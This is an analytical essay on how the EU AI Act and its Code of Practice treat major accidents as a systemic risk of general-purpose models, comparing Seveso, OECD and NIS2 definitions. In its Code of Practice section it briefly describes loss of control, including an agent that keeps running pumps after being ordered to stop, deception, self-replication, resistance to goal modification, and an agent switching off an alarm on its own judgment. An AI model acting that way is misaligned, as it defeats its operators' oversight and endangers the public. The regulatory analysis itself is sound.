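# Major accidents as a systemic risk in the EU AI Act

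## What the AI Act says about major accidents

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which companies build such products. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, and recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives major accidents as an example. The phrase "major accidents" does not occur in the articles of Chapter V, and no article defines it, so its legal effect depends on the provisions around it.

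### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream products. The model behind a chatbot that also writes code and interprets images fits this definition, but a model that only detects cracks in pipelines does not, even if missing a crack could be very dangerous.

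Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an analysis of the political agreement behind the law. Kutterer expected any such threshold to become less useful over time, because smaller models with more and better training data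 were already outperforming larger ones.

The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The compute test does not depend on how a model is used, so a frontier model connected to no machinery exceeds the threshold, but a modest model that runs the pumps in a chemical works does not. The Act covers that use, if at all, through its separate rules on high-risk AI systems.

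Once a model is in the class, Article 55 places four duties on its provider, in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
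- track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty applies to possible accidents, and the third applies once an accident has harmed someone. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, or satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

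The scope of the word "development" in the second duty is partly unclear. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act probably does not cover a laboratory accident involving a model that the company never releases, but it is less clear whether the Act covers an accident involving a model that the company later sells.

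### The definition of systemic risk

A risk of accidents is systemic only if it meets every part of the definition in Article 3(65). The Act defines "risk" itself as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can be as great a risk as a likely minor accident.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, this excludes any risk that weaker models also pose. Kutterer saw this problem early, noting that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 in 2023 had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The strict reading would exclude many accident risks, since a weak model can also give a plant operator the wrong valve setting. On a looser reading, it is enough that high capabilities cause the risk or greatly increase it. The preamble favours the looser reading. Recital 110 counts the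 spread of false content as a systemic risk, although weak models can also spread falsehoods. In *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which describes their cause without requiring that weaker models be free of them.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This fits the Act's first purpose under Article 1, which is to improve the internal market, though it is an odd condition to apply to an explosion. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from their harmful effects on society at large, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health. Accidents fit best under safety and public health. Because the text says "or", a model with few users can meet the condition through the harm it could cause. Kutterer's account of the December 2023 compromise has "and" instead,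 which would have required both reach and harmful effects. If the draft did read that way, the final wording is wider.

Those effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable". A provider must therefore look into the risk before the first accident, but it need not consider every imaginable accident.

The last part of the definition, "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", is the hardest to apply to accidents. The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build on the model, to the people who use their products. A flaw in a model that thousands of products share plainly spreads this way, but a fire at one factory does not, even if it kills many people. The grammar leaves open whether the risk or its effects must spread, and the answer could determine whether the definition covers a single large accident.

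Kutterer called these definitions tautological. Systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which depend in turn on a comparison with the most advanced models, and neither step measures harm. The criticism is mostly right, but Article 52 lets a provider argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, an option that would be pointless if the two were the same thing. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues more broadly that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, put it more mildly in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), saying that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

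### Recital 110

Recital 110 of the AI Act opens with an expressly non-exhaustive list of systemic risks. These include harm connected with "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors", serious consequences for public health and safety, effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital does not specify a number of deaths, an amount of damage or which sectors are critical.

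The AI Act says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. Factors that influence them include misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, the kinds of input and output it combines, how the provider releases it, and whether its guardrails can be removed. These factors help explain how accidents might happen. For example, an unreliable model with a good deal of autonomy and access to tools can cause damage that nobody intended.

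The recital then lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified. It begins with both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, so a provider that prepares only for attackers addresses just one of the two. Next come chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and the effects of tool use, including a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and harm to privacy. The last risk is that one event sets off a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", or a whole field of activity or community. This is the closest the recital comes to stating a scale, and it gives an upper limit but no minimum.

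### What a recital can do

EU legislators use recitals to explain why they adopted a law and what they meant by it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. It added in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. The AI Act reflects this difference in its wording on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which providers "should" do under Recital 115 and "shall" do under Article 55.

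The Commission can fine a provider for failing to assess a systemic risk as Article 55 requires, but not for ignoring recital 110. It can cite the recital as evidence that the legislators had major accidents in mind when they wrote "safety" into the definition of systemic risk, so a provider would struggle to argue that accidents fall outside the definition. The provider could still argue that the particular risk at issue is not specific to high-impact capabilities, or cannot spread along the value chain. The recital can help the Commission argue for a generous reading of those conditions, but it cannot remove them.

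### Where the words came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no category for systemic risk. It required developers who supplied models to others to do little more than cooperate with the makers of AI systems. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and still concentrated on high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of foundation models, the earlier name for general-purpose models, to reduce foreseeable dangers to people's health and safety, the environment, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators added systemic risk in the final talks, under Spain's presidency of the Council, and reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Kutterer, working from a leaked compromise text that the presidency had circulated the day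 before the agreement, already lists "major accidents and sector disruptions" among the recital's examples of systemic risk.

Much of the recital's international list comes from the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued the code and a set of guiding principles on 30 October 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The code's list of risks includes control of physical systems, self-replication, and a chain reaction that could affect a city, all of which reappear in the recital nearly word for word. The code's warning about lower barriers to weapons development, quoted in Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, also has a close counterpart in the recital. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations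 Developing Advanced AI System* contain no comparable list.

But the borrowed items appear in the part of the recital that credits "international approaches", while "major accidents" appears in the opening list, which the legislators credit to nobody. The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in that list resembles the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, whose structure the new rules followed in Kutterer's view. That law's own list of systemic risks does not include accidents. Kutterer does not attribute the phrase to any institution, and the Commission paper that guided the compromise was not public at the time. It remains an open question who added major accidents to the text and what kind of accident they had in mind, and interpreters have no explanation from the drafters to consult.

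### Serious incidents

The third duty in Article 55 rests on a different concept, which the Act does define. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
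- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The two concepts overlap only partly. One death is enough for a serious incident, even if nothing spreads along a value chain. A blackout has to be irreversible as well as serious to count under the second heading of the serious incident definition, so a large disruption that engineers repair within a day might qualify only through the injuries or damage it caused. The definition also refers to a malfunction of an AI *system*, while Article 55 addresses the provider of a *model*. Recital 115 connects the two by referring to a serious incident that the development or use of the model causes, but a recital can only guide the interpretation of the article.

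### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission could not impose fines during the first year. The Commission's exclusive enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

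Six days before those powers began, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change the definitions of serious incident, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk, or Articles 51, 55 and 101. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows no change to those definitions or to Articles 51 and 55. Recital 110 is unchanged too.

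The amending law changed two related sets of rules that bear on accidents. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give a code of practice general validity across the Union, and the law's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The law also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include the safety components of electricity, gas, water and road traffic networks. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these components. Until then, the detailed requirements for a system that uses a model to protect a power grid do not apply, although the provider must already assess the model's systemic risks.

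The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities still supervise critical infrastructure systems. After an accident on a power grid, the AI Office could therefore investigate the model while a national regulator investigates the system built on it.

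## What counts as a major accident or a disruption of a critical sector

To assess the risk of a major accident, a provider must decide what would count as one, and the AI Act does not specify this. An explosion at a refinery presumably counts and a wrong answer about a train time does not, but most debatable cases lie in between. Other EU law and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, both offer definitions that can be compared with the recital's wording.

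### The candidate definitions

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) already defines "major accident". This law, usually known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, regulates sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, proposes a graded vocabulary for harm from AI, including "AI disaster" for the gravest events and "serious AI hazard" for grave harm that has not happened yet. The AI Act's own term "serious incident" is the third candidate for a definition.

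| Term | Harm required | Scale required | Cause required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accident (Seveso III) | Serious danger to human health or the environment, immediate or delayed | No minimum | Uncontrolled developments at a regulated site, involving a dangerous substance |
| AI disaster (OECD) | A serious AI incident that also disrupts the functioning of a community or society | Enough that it may test or exceed the community's capacity to cope | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
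| Serious AI hazard (OECD) | None yet, but a serious AI incident or AI disaster could plausibly follow | That of the possible harm | As for an AI disaster |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | Any of the four harms in Article 3(49) | One death is enough | An incident or malfunction of an AI system, directly or indirectly |

Under the Seveso Directive, an accident can be major if it creates danger without causing damage, so a toxic cloud that drifts over a town and hurts nobody can qualify. A member state must notify the Commission of a major accident that has any of the consequences listed in an annex, such as one death, six workers in hospital for at least a day, or €2 million of damage on the site. Another is a cut in water, electricity, gas or telephone service that lasts more than two hours and adds up to at least 1,000 person-hours, such as 400 people losing power for two and a half hours.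 These thresholds govern reporting and do not define a major accident, but they show that an accident can be major in EU law without being catastrophic.

The condition on cause is much stricter. A Seveso accident must involve a dangerous substance at a regulated site, which rules out most train crashes and blackouts, however many people die. The directive's definitions apply only "for the purposes of this Directive", and recital 110 does not refer to it, so Seveso is useful here as a comparison but is not a source of law. A provider could use the directive's description of harm without requiring a dangerous substance, but it would then be choosing for itself which part of the definition to keep.

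Perset and Aranda based their definition of "AI disaster" on the definitions of "disaster" used by the UN's disaster-risk office and the Red Cross federation. Under their definition, an event qualifies by how much it strains a community, not by how many victims it has, and its effects may be localised. A village losing its water supply for weeks might count, while an air crash that kills 200 people near a large city might not if the emergency services could cope. The OECD terms also cover intentional misuse, which the ordinary meaning of "accident" excludes. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how bad a serious incident must be, so the OECD terms cannot supply the threshold that the EU has not set.

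The dates also make the OECD paper a weaker guide to what the Act's drafters meant by "major accidents". The OECD committee approved the paper in March 2024, but the phrase was already in the leaked compromise of December 2023. Perset and Aranda did align their definition of a serious AI incident with the draft Act, so the borrowing went from the Act to the paper. A European Commission official co-chaired the expert group behind the paper, so some of the same people were involved in both texts. That is weak evidence of what "major accidents" means, because the paper never defines the phrase.

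The Act's own term "serious incident" is the least likely match for "major accident", because the legislators could have used that term in the recital but chose a different one.

### Critical sectors

The Act also does not define the recital's other phrase, "disruptions of critical sectors", but it does define a related term, "critical infrastructure". Article 3(62) gives that term the meaning it has in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services against every kind of hazard. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, explains that it covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. A single electricity substation can therefore be critical infrastructure,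 but its failure would not obviously disrupt a sector, which is a whole branch of activity such as energy or transport.

The directive gives some guidance on scale. It requires critical entities, the operators that member states have identified as essential, to report significant disruptions, normally within 24 hours of learning of them. Significance depends in particular on the number and proportion of users affected, the duration, and the geographical area. The directive sets no figures for these, and member states may set their own thresholds when they identify critical entities. National authorities must also tell the Commission about any incident that might significantly affect essential services in six or more member states, which provides one marker of European scale.

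A payment network can be critical infrastructure under the AI Act even though its operator follows other resilience rules. The directive exempts critical entities in banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from most of its resilience duties, but its annex still includes these sectors, and the exemption does not change the definition of critical infrastructure. Karathanasis nevertheless leaves the three sectors out when he lists the domains in which an AI-related disruption would require notification.

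The EU's main cybersecurity law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, has the closest wording to "critical sectors". *Sectors in Scope*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls the directive's two lists "sectors of high criticality" and "other critical sectors". The first list contains energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, the management of IT services for businesses, public administration and space. The second adds postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, digital providers such as search engines, and research.

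On this reading, much of the economy is critical. But the lists are meant to determine which organisations must follow cybersecurity rules, not to measure harm. A software fault at one parcel company, for example, occurs in a critical sector but does not disrupt the whole sector. A workable meaning for the recital probably needs both directives, NIS2 to identify the sectors and the resilience directive to assess the size of the disruption, but the Act contains no instruction to combine them.

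### Whether the plurals raise the threshold

In May 2024, shortly before the Act was published, Karathanasis made the most specific argument about the recital's wording. Article 3(49) refers in the singular to harm to "a person's health" and disruption of critical infrastructure, while Recital 110 refers to major accidents, disruptions and critical sectors. In his view, the plurals have "widened" the scope, making the result closer to what the OECD calls an AI disaster than to a serious incident.

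"Widened" describes the breadth of the harm. For a single event, the comparison with an AI disaster implies a higher threshold, because AI disasters are a minority of serious AI incidents. If he is right, a foreseeable accident that would kill one person falls outside the recital's example, even though it would have to be reported if it happened.

The plurals are weak support for Karathanasis's conclusion that the recital refers to larger events. Plurals in a list of risks usually name a kind of event, as in "insurance against fires". Article 55 likewise tells providers to report "serious incidents", and nobody takes that to mean that a single incident can go unreported. The nouns and adjectives are better evidence. "Major" must exclude some accidents, and a sector is larger than a piece of infrastructure. The definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the Union market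 and the possibility of spread at scale. These points make his conclusion plausible, although he bases it on the plurals.

"AI disaster" is still an imperfect substitute for "major accident". It could exclude the air crash near a city, which most people would call a major accident, and include the village without water, which they might not. A high threshold for each accident also doesn't make small ones irrelevant. If a widely used model caused one death in each of several hundred hospitals, no single death would be a major accident, but the total could be a serious consequence for public health, which the recital lists separately. Perset and Aranda allow for this by counting a series of events as well as a single one.

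Karathanasis also noted that the recital covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, whereas a serious incident must already have happened. He called this a contradiction in the Act and linked the foreseeable effects to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard. The link is sound, but the Act does not contradict itself, because the recital concerns the duty to assess risks and the definition of a serious incident concerns the separate duty to report. The OECD's test may differ slightly from the recital's, since harm that could "plausibly" follow may include less likely outcomes than harm that is reasonably foreseeable.

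### How researchers used the wording

When researchers turned the recital into categories for study, they tended to leave out major accidents. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk, including control, democracy, discrimination, economy, security and warfare, and 50 sources of risk. It derives them from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in three academic databases.

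Uuk and colleagues quote recital 110 in full and list major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among the Act's systemic risks, but neither has its own category among the 13 in their taxonomy. Its sources of risk do include several ways an accident could happen, such as overreliance on AI in critical sectors, errors in systems that operate too fast for people to correct, and "combination failures" of regulation, management and operation.

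Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. If that were part of the legal meaning, a major accident would be an odd example of a systemic risk. But their search terms paired AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" and "societal harm", and did not include "accident" or "critical infrastructure", so they may have missed engineering research on these subjects. They also described their taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review of the papers.

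An older tradition does include accidents. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) quotes a 2003 OECD report on risks to the systems on which society depends. That report covered five categories: industrial accidents, natural disasters, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety.

In a companion study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 safety measures would reduce four risks drawn from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, biased or discriminatory models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The study had no separate category for major accidents, which the recital mentions together with disruptions of critical sectors.

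The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with 70 to 91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The share was 70 to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62 to 87% for independent audits before release. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The two highest-rated measures resemble duties that Article 55 already imposes, although the experts' version of incident reporting also included near misses.

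These opinions about the measures don't show whether the measures prevent accidents. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. They acknowledge as a weakness that only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. An accident at a single plant might also call for different safeguards from a disruption across a sector, but the survey had no questions about accidents, so its results could not show any such difference.

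### Whether the category is too vague

Critics of the Act's wording have focused mostly on systemic risk as a whole, but their criticism also applies to major accidents. Carey describes systemic risk as an open-ended, shifting category and says the Act largely leaves the companies that create the risk to decide what it covers. He expects those companies to favour risks they can quantify and model.

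*Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* is a summary by the Chair AI Regulation of a 2025 paper by Karathanasis, who works in that research group. He finds "high-impact" capabilities and "significant impact" on the market unclear and partly redundant, and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. According to the summary, a provider might concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic. With major accidents, a provider could also claim that the accident is not major, and nothing in the Act would contradict that claim.

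The usual reply is that lawmakers cannot list the dangers of a technology that changes every few months. Carey reports that the legislators meant systemic risk to be a flexible and proactive category, and he accepts that rigid rules make it harder for regulators to adapt. He gives the example of EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the practice because taking the large fish weakened the stock. A precise definition of an AI accident written in 2023 might also have become outdated.

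This argument is a better defence of an open list than of undefined entries. Legislators can leave room for new risks and still explain the ones they name. The Seveso definition gives emissions, fires and explosions only as examples, but sets the conditions that any other event must meet. Hacker and colleagues suggest criteria that could serve a similar purpose for AI: the scale of the damage, collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and the complexity that lets a failure cascade. A regulator could apply these without knowing in advance what form an accident would take.

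Accidents should also be among the easier risks to define. Carey considers the threats to life from AI in critical infrastructure and medical equipment tangible and quantifiable, but finds threats to democracy abstract and diffuse. Engineers have counted deaths, injuries and hours of lost service for decades. "Major accidents" is vague more because legislators did not explain the term than because accidents are hard to define.

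### The outages of November 2026

A run of technical failures in November 2026 shows how much the meanings differ. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported them for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. On 11 November a fault in an upgrade interrupted Microsoft's email and workplace services worldwide. Two days later a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug delayed transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The next day Apple and the hotel company Marriott also had failures, and a classified network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline.

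The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI did not cause its outage. The only link to AI that emerged was indirect. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to fix them. The US director of national intelligence said that some of the NSA's systems did not come back up after this patching.

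The following comparison is an illustration that assumes the American outages happened in a member state. Neither the reporters nor any authority they quote compared these events with EU law.

None of the outages would be a Seveso accident, because no dangerous substance was involved. The grounding of flights would very probably be a disruption of a critical sector, because transport is on both directives' lists and a nationwide stop of four hours ranks high on number of users affected, duration and area. It would still not show a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the size of an event cannot settle whether the Act applies and nothing connects this one with the capabilities of a general-purpose model.

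The NSA outage is smaller but harder to classify. The OECD's basic definition of an AI incident includes harm that the *use* of an AI system indirectly leads to, so a failed repair of flaws that AI helped to find could qualify, if an intelligence network counts as critical infrastructure. It would not be an AI disaster, because no community stopped functioning. Article 3(49) is narrower in this respect because it covers only an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and the AI that helped to find the flaws apparently did what its users wanted. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also did not report any irreversible disruption.

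The foreseeable risk is a separate question from the event. If advanced models find flaws faster than hospitals, banks and airports can safely repair them, hurried patching could cause much larger outages, and after November 2026 a provider could hardly call such outages unforeseeable. The risk also depends on high capabilities, because weak models find fewer serious flaws. But the harm would spread through security updates rather than through products built on the model, so a provider could argue that it does not propagate "across the value chain".

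## How the Code of Practice handles major accidents

The Code of Practice turns the duty to assess systemic risks into a procedure that companies can follow. Nine independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks. A signatory must also consider major accidents, but it may then conclude that they are not a systemic risk of its model and not assess them further.

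### The two routes in Measure 2.1

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out two routes for identifying systemic risks. One leads straight to the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these four as a "mandatory floor". On the other route, the signatory works out for itself which further risks are systemic:

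1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

Signatories consider major accidents at the start of this longer route, when they compile the list of risks. Appendix 1.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names five types of risk taken from the Act's definition, including risks to safety and to public health. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon". "Risks of major accidents" comes first, followed by risks to "critical sectors or infrastructure" and more than a dozen others, from privacy to non-human welfare. The appendix does not assign the examples to the five types, so a major accident could be a risk to safety, to public health or to both.

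When compiling the list, a signatory must take into account what it knows about serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore bring a particular kind of accident to every signatory's attention without amending the Code. A signatory that drops a risk from the list must keep track of the key decisions in its assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

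Following the procedure does not guarantee compliance with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* says that adherence brings a presumption of conformity, as do Hacker and colleagues, but the Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Any presumption must therefore be rebuttable. If a signatory dropped major accidents from consideration for a poor reason, the Commission could still find a breach of Article 55.

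### Accidents already on the mandatory list

Some accidents fall under the four specified risks, regardless of what a signatory decides about other risks. The CBRN entry covers risks from enabling "attacks or accidents". For example, if a model gives a laboratory worker a faulty protocol and a pathogen escapes, the provider should have assessed the risk of that biological accident.

It is harder to tell whether the CBRN entry covers chemical accidents. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might mismanage a refinery and release toxic gas, which is a chemical accident in the ordinary sense and probably a major accident under the Seveso Directive. The entry could cover this, because it introduces its references to malicious actors and "weapons or materials" with "includes", which the Code's glossary makes open-ended. However, "enabling" suggests a model that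 helps people to do something, and the surrounding words are about weapons. The drafters probably meant this narrower reading, but a provider whose model runs chemical plants would be taking a risk by relying on it.

The cyber offence entry covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. It covers a hacker who uses a model to shut down a city's pumps, but not an agent that shuts them down by mistake.

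Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that keeps running the pumps after its operators order it to stop fits this description. The case is less clear if the agent makes a mistake but stops when told to, because its operators arguably could not direct it *reliably*. But on that reading almost any malfunction would be a loss of control, and most of the causes the entry lists, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification, are much more serious than a mistake.

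The events outside the Code's four specified systemic risks are mostly unintended failures in industry, transport and health care, which most people would call major accidents. In these cases nobody attacks anything, and the operators could have stopped the model if they had noticed the failure. For example, a model might route two trains onto one track or repeat a tenfold dosing error across a hospital's wards.

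### A failure at a water utility

In a hypothetical example of the longer route, a software company builds an agent on a frontier model and sells it to water utilities, where it reads the sensors, sets the pumps and controls the dose of disinfectant. At one utility, the agent misreads a recalibrated sensor and cuts the dose for two days, and several thousand people fall ill. What should the model's provider have done about this risk before release?

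The provider should have put the risk on its list. It doesn't sell anything to water utilities, but under the Code's preamble, signatories should consider the software into which others may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The case also matches two of the examples in Appendix 1.1, major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure.

Several of the possible sources of systemic risk listed in Appendix 1.3 also apply to major accidents. The relevant capabilities are operating autonomously, using tools and controlling physical systems. The relevant propensity, the Code's word for a model's tendency to behave in some way, is "lack of performance reliability". Other relevant sources are access to critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and the use of a model for work that does not match its abilities.

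The provider then compares the risk with the three "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). One is a significant impact on the Union market. An outbreak in one town would probably not meet this condition, but a fault in an agent that runs 400 utilities could. Another is spread at scale across the value chain, which a flaw in the shared model meets more easily than an accident at one utility. For both conditions, the provider should therefore assess the flaw and everything that depends on the model, instead of a single accident. The third is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider's best argument for dropping the risk is that it doesn't meet this condition.

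### Whether unreliability can be "specific to" high-impact capabilities

On the strict reading of the phrase, the provider could argue that the accident came from a lack of capability, since a better model would have noticed the recalibration. The chairs and vice-chairs gave this argument some support in a statement published with the chapter. They wrote that the core of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to frontier capabilities, and they asked the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had drafted the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

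The reply is that no utility would let a weak model control its water treatment. People hand over the work because the model is highly capable, and its remaining errors then do more damage than they could when an engineer checked each step. On this view, the accident depends on high capabilities, even though a less capable model could make the same error.

The list of sources of systemic risk includes "lack of performance reliability", and the glossary defines a source as a factor that may give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". This seems to support the reply, since the entry would be strange if unreliability could never lead to a systemic risk. But the entry also has a use on the strict reading, because an unreliable model could contribute to a biological accident or a loss of control, which are already on the mandatory list.

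Another part of the appendix favours the provider. Appendix 1.2.2 lists "contributing characteristics", which count towards a finding of systemic risk but are not essential to it. One of them is that the risk "increases with model capabilities". This entry would add little if every risk that grows with capability were already specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code therefore seems to require a closer connection to high-impact capabilities than that, but it does not explain how close.

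The answer may depend on how the accident happens. If the agent misreads one sensor, a mistake simple software could also make, the provider has a good case for dropping the risk. But an agent might instead reschedule twelve pumping stations over a month, switch off an alarm it has judged faulty, and leave the plant in a configuration the engineers cannot understand. That accident requires planning and autonomy that only advanced models have, and it is hard to see what would count as specific if this does not.

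The order of the steps adds to this problem. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios only for systemic risks that the signatory has already identified, so a provider can drop the general category of "major accidents" before writing down the specific scenario that would have met the condition. A careful signatory would sketch the scenarios first, which the Code allows but does not require.

### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to accept it

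If the provider keeps the risk, it analyses the major accident in the same way as the four specified risks. It develops scenarios, gathers information such as past incident data, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and traces how the harm could occur. For the water agent, an obvious test would be a simulated treatment plant with faulty sensors. Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

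In an example with invented figures, 400 utilities each let the agent make 50 important adjustments a day, or 7.3 million a year in total. If one adjustment in ten million makes the water unsafe without anyone noticing in time, the expected number of accidents is 0.73 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − e^(−0.73), or about 52%.

The weakest assumption here is that accidents at different utilities are independent, because all the utilities run the same model. A century might pass without accidents until a flawed update causes 73 in one day, which gives the same average of 0.73 a year. Accidents clustered like this are much closer to what the Act means by systemic risk than accidents spread over a century, and a provider that reports only the average would miss the difference.

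Testing could not easily confirm such a low error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, the provider would need about 30 million independent trials without a failure. However, the Code also allows qualitative estimates and gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example, so a provider could comply without these calculations.

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. The normal method is to define tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. Capability tiers work for weapons, where a more capable model is usually more dangerous, but they suit accidents badly, because a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes.

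If capability tiers are unsuitable, a signatory may use other criteria, but only for risks outside the four specified in the Code. For example, the provider could set a maximum rate of unsafe actions in the simulated plant, with a safety margin for conditions the simulation leaves out. A biological accident falls under CBRN, one of the four specified risks, so it needs capability tiers even where a failure rate would be more informative. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release, then reassess the risk before going ahead.

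### How the drafts changed

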